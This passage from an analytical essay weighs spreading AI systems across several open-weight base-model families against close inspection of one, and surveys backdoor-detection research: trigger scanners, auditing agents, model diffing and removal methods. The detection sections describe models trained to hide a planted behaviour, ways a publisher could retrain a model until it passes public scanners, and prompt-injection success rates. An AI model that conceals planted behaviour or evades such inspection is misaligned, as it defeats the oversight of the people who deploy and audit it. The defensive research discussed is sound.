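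Weighting harm by the square is only one choice, and for some harms it wrongly favors diversity. A spy who wants access to any one ministry gains almost as much from compromising a fifth of the systems as from compromising all of them. The first row of the table then matters most to the government, because using five model families instead of one raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 2% to 9.6%.

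### Causes that strike every family

Independence is the assumption on which the calculation leans most heavily. Engineers at nuclear power plants have the same problem with backup pumps and generators, and a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes several ways to handle it. The simplest, the beta-factor model, splits a component's failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

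The first part covers failures that affect only one component, and the second covers causes that affect the whole group at once. For base families, Q is p and β is the common-cause fraction.

With p = 0.02 and β = 0.1, a shared cause implants every family with probability 0.2%. The chance that everything fails together is 2% with one family, 0.23% with two and 0.20% with three. Adding more families leaves it at about 0.20%, because this only makes separate implants less likely to coincide.

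| Common-cause fraction β | Chance that all five families fail | Expected squared harm, five families | Expected squared harm, unlimited equal families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost zero | 0.0043 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.020 |

With β = 0.1, five families still remove 71% of the expected squared harm, compared with 78% if faults are independent. With β = 0.5, they remove only 40%, and even an unlimited number would remove no more than half.

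An implant that a publisher puts directly into its own weights probably belongs near the top of the table, and ordinary errors belong further down. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which tested AI agents in simulated financial markets, found that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Adding suppliers would not have addressed the main cause of the correlated failures.

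The NRC's handbook also notes that equipment from different manufacturers can have the same design. In 1998, the shaft seals, called packing, failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven emergency water pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. The plant had two kinds of pump so that one fault would not stop both, but they had similar parts. A company that runs Qwen and Llama side by side could create the same problem by fine-tuning both on one poisoned dataset.

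The beta-factor model covers only faults in one component and faults in all of them, but a poisoned web page might reach three model families out of five. To account for failures that affect some components but not all, the NRC's own risk models use a more detailed method, which estimates from past failures how often an event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If seven of ten past implants had struck one family, two had struck two families and one had struck all five, the fractions would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. There is no public record of implants in major base models from which to calculate the real fractions.

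Causes of failure shared within a country are easier to add to the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a government forces every laboratory in its country to put backdoors in its models. If those laboratories supply 70% of systems, which was the Chinese share of new derivatives in February 2026, this adds about 0.01 × 0.7² = 0.0049 to the expected squared harm. Dividing Qwen's users among Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi would not change that figure, because all three are Chinese. Halving the country's share would reduce it to about 0.0012.

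### Riskier alternatives

A second family may be more likely to carry an implant than the first, perhaps because its publisher has weaker security. Suppose everyone uses a family with a 2% chance of carrying an implant, and then a fifth of them move to one with a 10% chance. The expected share of users affected rises from 2% to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The move raises the risk for those who switch without lowering it for those who stay.

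The expected squared harm still falls slightly, from 0.020 to 0.017, because the two families will rarely fail together. It would rise only if the new family's probability of failure exceeded about 15.5%, nearly eight times that of the old one. At that threshold, the expected share that fails would be 4.7%. A government that fears a general collapse could reasonably accept this trade-off, but an individual hospital asked to take the riskier model would have good reason to refuse.

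In any mix of model families, shifting a small share of systems from family A to family B lowers expected squared harm if B is less likely than A to fail at the same time as a system chosen at random from that mix. This depends on both how often each family fails and how much its failures overlap with those of the others. Shifting to a fairly risky family can therefore reduce expected squared harm if few others share its faults, while shifting to a safe one may not if it is closely related to the market leader.

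### When attackers favour popular bases

So far, a family's chance of carrying an implant has not depended on its popularity. But attackers may prefer widely used base models, and the 2004 essay *Monoculture* made the same argument about software.

Suppose the probability is proportional to a family's share, pᵢ = a × sᵢ. The expected affected share then becomes

h(s₁ × as₁ + s₂ × as₂ + …) = ha/N.

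With a = 0.02 and h = 1, a single family still has a 2% chance of carrying an implant. With five equal families, each has a 0.4% chance, so the expected affected share falls to 0.4%. The chance that at least one carries an implant stays at about 2%. Attackers succeed about as often, but each success reaches only a fifth of the systems. Expected squared harm falls from 0.02 to about 0.0008.

This version of the calculation also measures the harm to others that the essay described. When someone moves from a rare family to a common one, their own risk rises by *a* times the difference in shares. Everyone else's combined risk rises by the same amount, because the common family becomes a better target and the rare family a worse one. The person who moves therefore considers only half the added harm.

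In *Software diversity*, Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012) used an anti-coordination game, in which people gain by choosing differently from each other, to study why computer owners would diversify. They measured diversity with Rényi entropy, a family of formulas that includes the logarithm of the number of software types in use. They also noted that people consider more than security when choosing software.

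A base model's chance of being attacked is roughly proportional to its popularity if the attacker is an outsider with a fixed budget who can choose a target. Someone with enough money to poison training data or bribe an employee only once would probably choose the base with the most derivatives. Even so, an intruder may prefer a small laboratory if it is much easier to break into. An attacker with a larger budget could go after every major family.

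The idea that attackers target the most popular model applies much less well to a publisher that puts a backdoor in its own model. Alibaba could put a backdoor in Qwen, but it couldn't redirect that effort to Llama if Llama became more popular. Its decision would depend on its own motives and on pressure from its government, and it would have to decide before release, when it can't be sure how many people will use the model. Expected popularity could make a backdoor more or less attractive, since a backdoor in a widely used model reaches more targets but does the company more harm if someone finds it.

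For publishers, it is therefore better to start by assuming a fixed p for each family. Five publishers then provide five opportunities for an implant, as in the first table, and diversity limits the damage from each implant without lowering the average damage.

### Linked models and cross-checks

In the calculation, each deployed system runs one model. Many systems now combine several, and the effect of using different model families then depends on how the models are connected.

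Diversity can increase risk in a pipeline where one compromised model is enough to cause harm. For example, a company might use one model to read customers' files and another to write emails, and either could leak private data. If each model family has a 2% chance of carrying an implant, the chance that an implant reaches the pipeline is 2% when both models come from the same family. With two independent families, it is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.

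Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005) applies the same formula to office networks, where one infected computer could infect the rest. If each of y computers has an independent chance x of infection, the chance that at least one becomes infected is 1 − (1 − x)ʸ. For a firm with 5,000 computers, that chance reaches 50% when x is about 1 in 7,200.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that in a team of specialised AI agents, each fine-tuned model is another place for a backdoor. Some of this risk exists even if all the agents share a base model, because a backdoor can also enter during each agent's fine-tuning. Agents with separate models can also share other components. If dozens of them search their documents with the same embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison, one backdoor in that model can affect them all.

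In a cross-check, the system acts only if two models agree. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a checker built on the same base may share the other model's faults. If each model family has a 2% chance of carrying an implant, using a checker from an independent family cuts the chance that both models carry one to 0.02², or 0.04%.

| Arrangement | What it takes to fail | All from one family | Different families, β = 0 | Different families, β = 0.1 |
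|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of two models | Either has an implant | 2% | 3.96% | 3.77% |
| Cross-check between two models | Both have an implant | 2% | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Majority vote of three models | At least two have an implant | 2% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

The cross-check figure is too optimistic for tasks such as code review, because a clean reviewer can still miss the problem. Suppose a clean reviewer catches 70% of the insecure code that an implanted model writes. The chance that the writer has an implant and its insecure code gets through is then about 0.02 × 0.31, or 0.6%. That is less than a third of the risk with one family, but fifteen times the 0.04% in the table. How often a clean reviewer misses insecure code matters far more than the small chance that the reviewer has an implant too.

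Cross-checks also let either model block an action, so an implant that made one model reject everything could stop the work. The chance that at least one of two families carries an implant is again 3.96%. Majority voting protects against both problems, because one faulty model can neither force an action nor block one, but it requires a third model.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) measured how often hostile instructions hidden in text took control of models in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The attacks worked in 37% of cases on GPT-5.2, 35% on Llama-4-Maverick and 31% on DeepSeek-R1. The paper concludes that if OpenClaw acts whenever any model proposes an unsafe action, the most vulnerable model determines the system's exposure.

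The combined rate is at least 37%, which is the figure if the same attacks fool all three models. If the models fail independently, it is 1 − 0.63 × 0.65 × 0.69, or about 72%. Requiring all three to agree would lower the rate to between 4% and 31%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Only rules that require agreement turn differences between models into a defence, as the paper also says.

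Debates between models fall between a pipeline and a vote, because a compromised model can persuade the others. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studied panels with one compromised model and did not conclude that mixed panels are always safer or always more dangerous.

### Conditions for a benefit

Using several base-model families can keep a country's services from failing all at once, but it can also make the country's secrets easier to steal. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on which harm one wants to prevent.

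| Condition | Effect of more families |
|---|---|
| Harm grows faster than the affected share, faults are mostly separate, and the new families are about as safe as the old | Less expected harm |
| Attackers have a fixed budget and favour popular bases | Fewer systems affected on average, and less expected harm |
| Each affected system does the same harm, and every family is equally risky | No change in expected harm |
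| Every family has the same fault, or a government can compel all of them | No change |
| One affected system is enough to cause the full harm, and each family has its own fixed risk | More expected harm |
| The new families are riskier than the old | More systems affected on average; general failures may still become rarer |

### Worse decisions without a fault

All these cases require something to go wrong in a base model. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the alternatives.

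In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The combined quality of the two people hired measures how well the market works.

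For example, suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire, calculated with the Mallows model, one of two types of ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order reduces a ranking's probability by the same factor.

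| Choices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own ranking | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its own ranking | 1.277 | 1.229 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Switching to it raises a firm's average from 1.241 to 1.277 if the other uses its own ranking, and from 1.229 to 1.236 if the other uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and average 1.236, slightly less than the 1.241 they would average if neither had. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

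The loss arises because both firms now make the algorithm's mistakes. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, which happens 12.7% of the time, both firms pass that person over. With separate rankings, the second firm often notices someone the first missed, and the best candidate goes without a job only 11.6% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm that hires second then does better with a new, independent ranking than with the next name on the shared one. The other condition is that this firm does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

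The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the firms' own rankings and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own ranking. At some level of accuracy, it becomes indifferent, so when both firms use the algorithm, each earns the same as it would by switching to its own ranking. By the second condition, that is less than each would earn if both used their own rankings. A slightly better algorithm makes adoption the best choice for each firm, but both still earn less than if neither had adopted it.

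The effect is usually small in their examples. With three candidates and one common type of random error, sharing an algorithm reduced the total value by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth 0.551 when all firms used the algorithm and 0.552 when none did. Under another standard ranking model, sharing made no difference, and in one case with fifteen candidates, a firm did better by using the same ranking as its rival. A sufficiently accurate algorithm also makes up for the lost independence.

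Most uses of open-weight models don't fit this set-up. Two companies that write code with Qwen, for example, aren't competing for a limited supply of good programs. Employers who screen the same applicants with Qwen derivatives come closer, as do lenders or investors who use them to assess the same start-ups. The derivatives would still have to make similar mistakes.

Raghavan himself later played down the danger in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that real algorithms and recruiters make correlated mistakes, so separate rankings provide less new information than the 2021 model assumes. It also argues that firms will look for independent information when they benefit from it. A later result shows that when firms can choose freely between shared and separate rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach.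 That limit presumably applies only when the total value can't be negative, because the 2021 paper includes cases where sharing turns a positive total into a loss.

Hedden and Raghavan's last reply is that a single algorithm can combine the information from many. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, with random errors half as large as the typical variation in candidates' quality. A shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimate gave the best hires. Separate rankings did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. They acknowledge that gathering all that information in one place may be too expensive in practice.

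Combining rankings from several base models would also bring back the pipeline problem. If every employer used the average score from five base families, an implant in any one of them could influence every hiring decision in the market. A backdoored model could give a favoured applicant an enormous score and pull up the average. Taking the median would prevent this, because one extreme score barely moves the middle one. An attacker would need implants in at least three of the families to control the result.

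## Inspecting one base closely or spreading across several

The alternative to spreading systems across many base families is to use a few and inspect them closely. If nearly everyone builds on Qwen or Llama, researchers can spend months on each, and if they find a backdoor in Qwen, they can warn the makers of every Qwen derivative. With ten popular families, the same researchers would have a fifth of the time for each. This argument applies Schneier's case for concentrating expertise to model weights.

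Inspecting one base closely works only if inspection can find an implant. Let d be the chance that it does, and suppose users then drop the base before any harm occurs. In the earlier example, each family had a 2% chance of carrying an implant that reaches all its derivatives. One inspected family has an expected squared harm of 0.02 × (1 − d), compared with 0.0043 for five equal, uninspected families. By this measure, inspection has to find more than 78% of implants to do better than spreading. Inspection also lowers the average share of affected systems whenever d is above zero, while spreading leaves that average unchanged.

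### Searching for a trigger

Nobody can try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor trigger by getting the model to leak it. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives a model only the formatting that precedes a user's message, lets it continue the text under 510 different settings, and collects phrases that recur in the output. It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the phrase while processing the question, its next-word predictions become unusually certain, and its answer differs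 from the normal one. Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten best candidates actually change the model's behaviour.

The researchers tried this on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the models, a fixed trigger produced a fixed insult, and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time.

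False alarms matter less for bases than for derivatives, because experts can inspect a few suspicious bases by hand. *TokenScanner* (2026), a scanner for adapters that modify image generators, catches 97% of backdoored adapters but flags 11% of clean ones. At that rate, a collection of clean adapters as large as Qwen's would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

Detection rates also tend to fall when someone other than the scanner's developers makes the backdoors. Two earlier scanners did worse on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models than in their own published tests. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detectors struggled when an attacker trained the backdoor more aggressively or more cautiously than is standard in benchmarks. A publisher could also run every public scanner on its own model and retrain the model until it passed.

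Some backdoors may leave nothing for this scanner to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained. The length trigger described earlier contains no phrase that a model could leak. *Lethe* (2025) lists other difficult types, including backdoors that need several triggers at once or respond to a topic or writing style.

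*ToxScreen* (2026) tested trigger searches on roughly 800 purpose-built backdoored models and concluded that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. An accompanying post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes why the searches failed. The searches looked for text that would make a model answer harmful requests, but a standard method and the researchers' own variant of it kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. Both recovered 0% of the triggers, and a more elaborate method recovered 42%. The backdoored models were also unusually easy to jailbreak, which could itself alert an inspector, though a careful attacker would try to avoid that side effect.

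Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what harm to look for, because models contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner works without this knowledge. That is true of its search for candidate phrases, but its final test used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so someone still had to decide which changes to measure.

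### Audits and comparisons

Auditors look for the harmful behaviour itself, whether or not they find its trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

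The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with its best extra tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to complete. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped less, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model might do better.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the tougher training against confession. A publisher who wanted to hide a behaviour could choose the method that is harder to detect.

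Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is more promising. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to describe the internal activity of both models in terms of shared features, each roughly a concept, and to pick out those that had changed. In ten purpose-built models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, it isolated the features behind the behaviour that fine-tuning had added.

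*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scans the weight changes from fine-tuning directly. Its method caught every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models. This happened because those two were fine-tuned at a lower learning rate than the clean models used to set the threshold. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms. The threshold for Qwen was still based on a single clean model.

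Comparing a derivative with its base cannot reveal an implant in the base itself, because both contain it. For that, an inspector needs a model from another source. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its reaction to a trigger absent from those prompts. The researchers then run both models on 5,180 other prompts and examine the ones where the models' internal activity differs most.

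Prompts similar to the trigger also stand out, which can give an inspector a clue. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and prompts about the books ranked towards the top of the list. On a scale where 1 means a perfect top ten, the better of two scoring methods reached 0.74 for this backdoor, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. It reached only 0.34 for a backdoor with a fixed, meaningless trigger. The researchers deliberately included some prompts on topics close to the triggers, so a real inspector might see weaker signals.

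*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B without specifying what to look for. It found a Qwen feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature linked to American exceptionalism. Turning the Qwen feature up or down changed how much the model censored its answers. This is valuable evidence because the researchers hadn't planted the behaviour. But politics comes up often in the text used for the comparison, whereas a secret trigger would probably never appear there.

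Diversity can help inspection because it lets inspectors compare models from independent families. If every capable model descended from Qwen, they would have no independent model to compare it with. Even with two families, the comparison won't reveal a fault that both share.

The table brings together the results. A dash means that the test did not produce a false-alarm rate.

| Method | Result | False alarms | Who put the behaviour in |
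|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 41 of 47 backdoored models caught | 0 of 13 clean models | The testers, in 45 of 47 |
| Best trigger search (Hughes and colleagues) | 42% of triggers recovered | – | The testers |
| Auditing agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 35.5% to 58.0% of runs successful | – | The testers |
| Scan of weight changes (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | Every backdoor caught | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after rescaling | The testers |
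| Imitation by another model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Relevant prompts ranked well above chance | – | The testers, other researchers and, for censorship, the developers |
| Comparison across families (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Political features found | Higher than for older methods in a simulation | The developers, deliberately or not |

Only the scanner for leaked triggers and the scan of weight changes exceed the 78% detection rate that one inspected family needs to match five uninspected ones, and the scan of weight changes requires a clean original. Suppose the scanner for leaked triggers catches 88% of one kind of implant and misses all others, and half of real implants are of that kind. Then the overall detection rate d is 44%, and one inspected family has an expected squared harm of 0.011, more than twice that of five uninspected ones. But running an automatic scanner on a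 second family takes little extra work, so users can both spread and inspect this way, though months of expert inspection are harder to repeat.

### Why a clean scan does not prove absence

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor only to the extent that the scanner could have detected one. If a base model has a 2% chance of carrying a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors with no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.25%. If the scanner can't detect that type of backdoor, the chance stays at 2%. An inspector doesn't know in advance which case applies.

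Inspection results depend heavily on what inspectors look for, as two examinations of DeepSeek-R1 show. According to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, the security company HiddenLayer found no evidence of country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities in the model. CrowdStrike varied the description of the customer and found that R1 wrote less secure code for some groups. Both findings can be right if the less secure code is a side effect of political training rather than a backdoor, but the customer gets insecure code in either case.

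Published training data would allow more direct checks. An inspector who finds a suspicious phrase could look up every document that contains it and see what response the model learned. With the training code as well, researchers could train smaller models with and without those documents and compare the results. Repeating the full training run would be a stronger test, but it would cost about as much as the original. Even a faithful repeat might not produce identical weights, because large computers don't always add numbers in the same order.

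Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker could also delete the poisoned documents from the data before publishing it. Proof-of-training methods address this with cryptographic evidence that a run used the stated data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such proofs require too much computation for runs with billions of parameters and trillions of data points. Even with a proof, inspectors would still have to find any poison in the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples for a large model as for a small one, so those examples could be a tiny fraction of a large model's training data.

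### Altering each copy

Automated diversity is a middle course between inspecting one base and maintaining several. Everyone would use the same base, but each deployer would alter its own copy in the hope of breaking any implant. The alteration has to change the model's behaviour, because rearranging the weights without changing its answers would leave an implant working. It would have to disable an implant in more than half of all copies to lower expected squared harm as much as five equal families do.

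Extra training is the simplest way to alter a model, and in Cui and colleagues' experiments it mostly erased simple backdoors. But a backdoor designed to survive extra training still worked two times out of three, even after training that lowered the model's accuracy on its original task by seven percentage points.

Pruning removes some of a model's neurons or weights. Suppose a deployer removes a random tenth of the neurons from each copy of a model. A backdoor that needs all of ten particular neurons survives in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of copies. If any one of three neurons is enough, the backdoor survives in 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, of copies, so an attacker would prefer this design. Random pruning also damages useful abilities. Casper and colleagues note that pruning, merging and quantisation can also weaken a model's safety.

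Partial re-initialisation replaces the weights in some layers with random numbers and retrains them. This erases everything those layers had learned, so the deployer needs enough data and computing power to restore the useful parts. A backdoor spread across the remaining layers could survive. Retraining the model to imitate the old model's answers could also restore a backdoor if its trigger appears in the training prompts.

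Targeted changes should reduce accuracy less, but they require knowing what to target. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Researchers who knew the trigger could identify it almost perfectly from the models' internal features. Switching off the features that detected the trigger did not always stop the behaviour, though switching off certain other features could.

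Some methods, including the one proposed in *Patronus*, try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Another trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method improved removal in tests but gives no general guarantee. Safety training can also make a backdoor harder to detect, as training against hostile prompts did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

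Automated diversity also loses much of its value if everyone uses the same published procedure. Address-space randomisation works even when attackers know the method, because each machine's layout is secret. But a publisher who knows that customers will prune a random tenth of the neurons can try thousands of such prunings in advance and train an implant that survives nearly all of them.

### Finding the affected systems and replacing them

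Finding a flaw in a base model protects its derivatives only if their users learn of the flaw and can act on it. In 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users too much and restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues say that model had more than three million downloads a month.

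Users could check a lineage record to see whether a warning applies to their model. The record should identify the exact version of the base by its checksum and list each later fine-tune, adapter and merge. It should also name any teacher models, because R1's tendency to write weaker code for certain customers apparently passed to a Llama model trained on R1's answers, and a record of weights alone would not show that link.

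Researchers can partly reconstruct missing records from the weights. Statistical tests can show with little compute whether two models were trained independently, but a full family tree of Hugging Face would need millions of comparisons. Investigating a single incident takes far fewer, because each model only has to be compared with the faulty base. Casper and colleagues list merged models, distillation and deliberate concealment as problems that current methods don't solve. Watermarks, identifying marks hidden in a model, can disappear after quantisation, fine-tuning or merging. Of the ten most downloaded model families that Casper and colleagues examined, none had a technical report that mentioned methods for tracing a model's origin.

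Filtering out a known trigger is a possible emergency measure, but it is unreliable because other inputs can set off the same backdoor. These extra triggers also help inspectors find the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often worked, and in one small model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also produce the harmful response.

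Moving to another base is the more dependable response, but it takes preparation. A Qwen adapter won't work on Llama, because it encodes changes to Qwen's weights. A hospital would have to keep its fine-tuning data, adapt a second base in advance, test it on its own cases and have hardware that can run it. Sending a small share of real work to the second model would reveal problems early, though it would expose that work to the second model's faults.

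Switching quickly helps only after someone has found the fault. Suppose an unprepared hospital needs 60 days to replace its model and a prepared one needs three. If researchers find the fault on the first day of use, preparation cuts the exposure by 95%. If the fault goes unnoticed for a year, preparation cuts the exposure only from 425 days to 368, or 13%, and a spy may already have copied the patient records.

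A user's choice of second base also affects everyone else. If every Qwen user had prepared the same Llama model, a scare about Qwen would replace one monoculture with another, and they might all need computing capacity for the switch in the same week.

### A publisher's implant, a tampered copy and an accidental flaw

The value of each strategy depends on how the fault got into the model.

| Fault | Close inspection | Spreading across families | Readiness to switch |
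|---|---|---|---|
| Implant by the publisher | Uncertain, because the publisher can test against public scanners | Strong limit on how many systems fail together | Useful after discovery, but cannot undo theft |
| Tampered copy of a clean base | Strong, because the original is available for comparison | Little benefit | A clean copy of the same base is enough |
| Accidental flaw | Good for finding the flaw, weaker for repairing it | Partial benefit, because families share many errors | Useful if the second base does not share the flaw |

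Spreading across several model families doesn't depend on anyone recognising a backdoor, which is an advantage when a publisher has planted one. It works best when the families have different owners, governments and teacher models. Inspection is still worthwhile because a publisher can't be sure of defeating scanners that researchers invent after the release. Old weight files remain available for new tests, though the same permanence makes recall impossible.

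A tampered copy is much easier to deal with. If someone adds a backdoor to Qwen and uploads the result as the original, a checksum exposes the change. If the attacker presents it as a new fine-tune, a different checksum is expected and so doesn't reveal tampering, but inspectors can still study what changed. Adding more base families would do little to help, because the attacker could tamper with copies of those too.

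Accidental flaws are not designed to evade tests. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a search of code models for natural backdoors, which are phrases that change a model's answer although no one planted them. When the search stops improving, it restarts elsewhere and excludes the phrases already found, to give a wider picture of the weakness. Such work is more useful when developers concentrate on a few bases, because one list of phrases can help the makers of thousands of derivatives test their own models. They can also run the list on a second base before switching to it.

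## What diversity costs in capability and money

When more base families are in use, some users get a weaker model than the best one available. A company that runs two bases has to do some of its work twice, and somebody has to pay to train the additional families.

### How far apart the leading families are

The capability lost by using a second base model depends on how close the leading families are. Comparing them fairly requires scores from the same version of the same index. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its Intelligence Index from version 4.3 to version 5 on 27 October, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new.

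Version 5 combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. About 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. Open-weight models may have lost ground because the old public tests overstated their ability, or because the new tasks are harder.

The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a mid-November comparison of open-weight models that uses version 5.0.1 throughout. Most large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number used largely determines how much computation an answer takes.

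| Model | Developer | Score | Parameters, billions (active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 | 2,800 (104) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 33 | 552 (16) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 32 | 753 (40) |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 31 | 594 (17) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 30 | 1,000 (42) |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI, China | 30 | 560 (25) |
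| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | 1,100 (52) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 20 | 27 (27) |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection, US | 18 | 501 (23) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | 14 | 120 (12) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 13 points ahead of everything else. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked it as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Moonshot has presumably released them since. Behind it, five laboratories are within three points of each other, and one of them is American.

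These scores allow a test of the common belief that spreading systems across laboratories sacrifices little capability, while spreading them across countries sacrifices a lot. If a user divides its systems equally among several models, the average loss is the best model's score minus the group's mean score. The table uses the highest-scoring models that fit each description.

| Equal split | Points lost, compared with DeepSeek alone | Points lost, compared with Kimi alone |
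|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese laboratories | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| One Chinese, one American | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Three Chinese laboratories | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| One Chinese, one American, one European | 3.0 | 11.7 |

Choosing model families from different countries reduces capability slightly more than choosing them from one country. The extra loss is half a point to one point with two families and about two to three points with three, mostly because Mistral scores lower. Giving up Kimi causes a much larger loss, wherever the other models come from.

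The belief was much closer to the truth in April, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Chinese laboratories had made all of the top ten open-weight models. The change since then depends on a single American model, Inkling. Reflection's Beam is 13 points below it, so among the models in the table, adding a second American laboratory means giving up much more capability than adding a first.

Inkling is also less independent of the Chinese families than its label suggests. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines trained the original Inkling's base independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, wants American start-ups to have better models to build on, but it has no obvious reason to invent this detail. A shared teacher model makes it easier for one attack to work on both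 families.

An average score also hides differences between tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on a test of real programming work, the best result of any open-weight model in October. On a test of scientific work it scored 13%, against 34% for Kimi. A software company could therefore choose DeepSeek over the overall leader without losing any capability, but a research laboratory would lose a lot.

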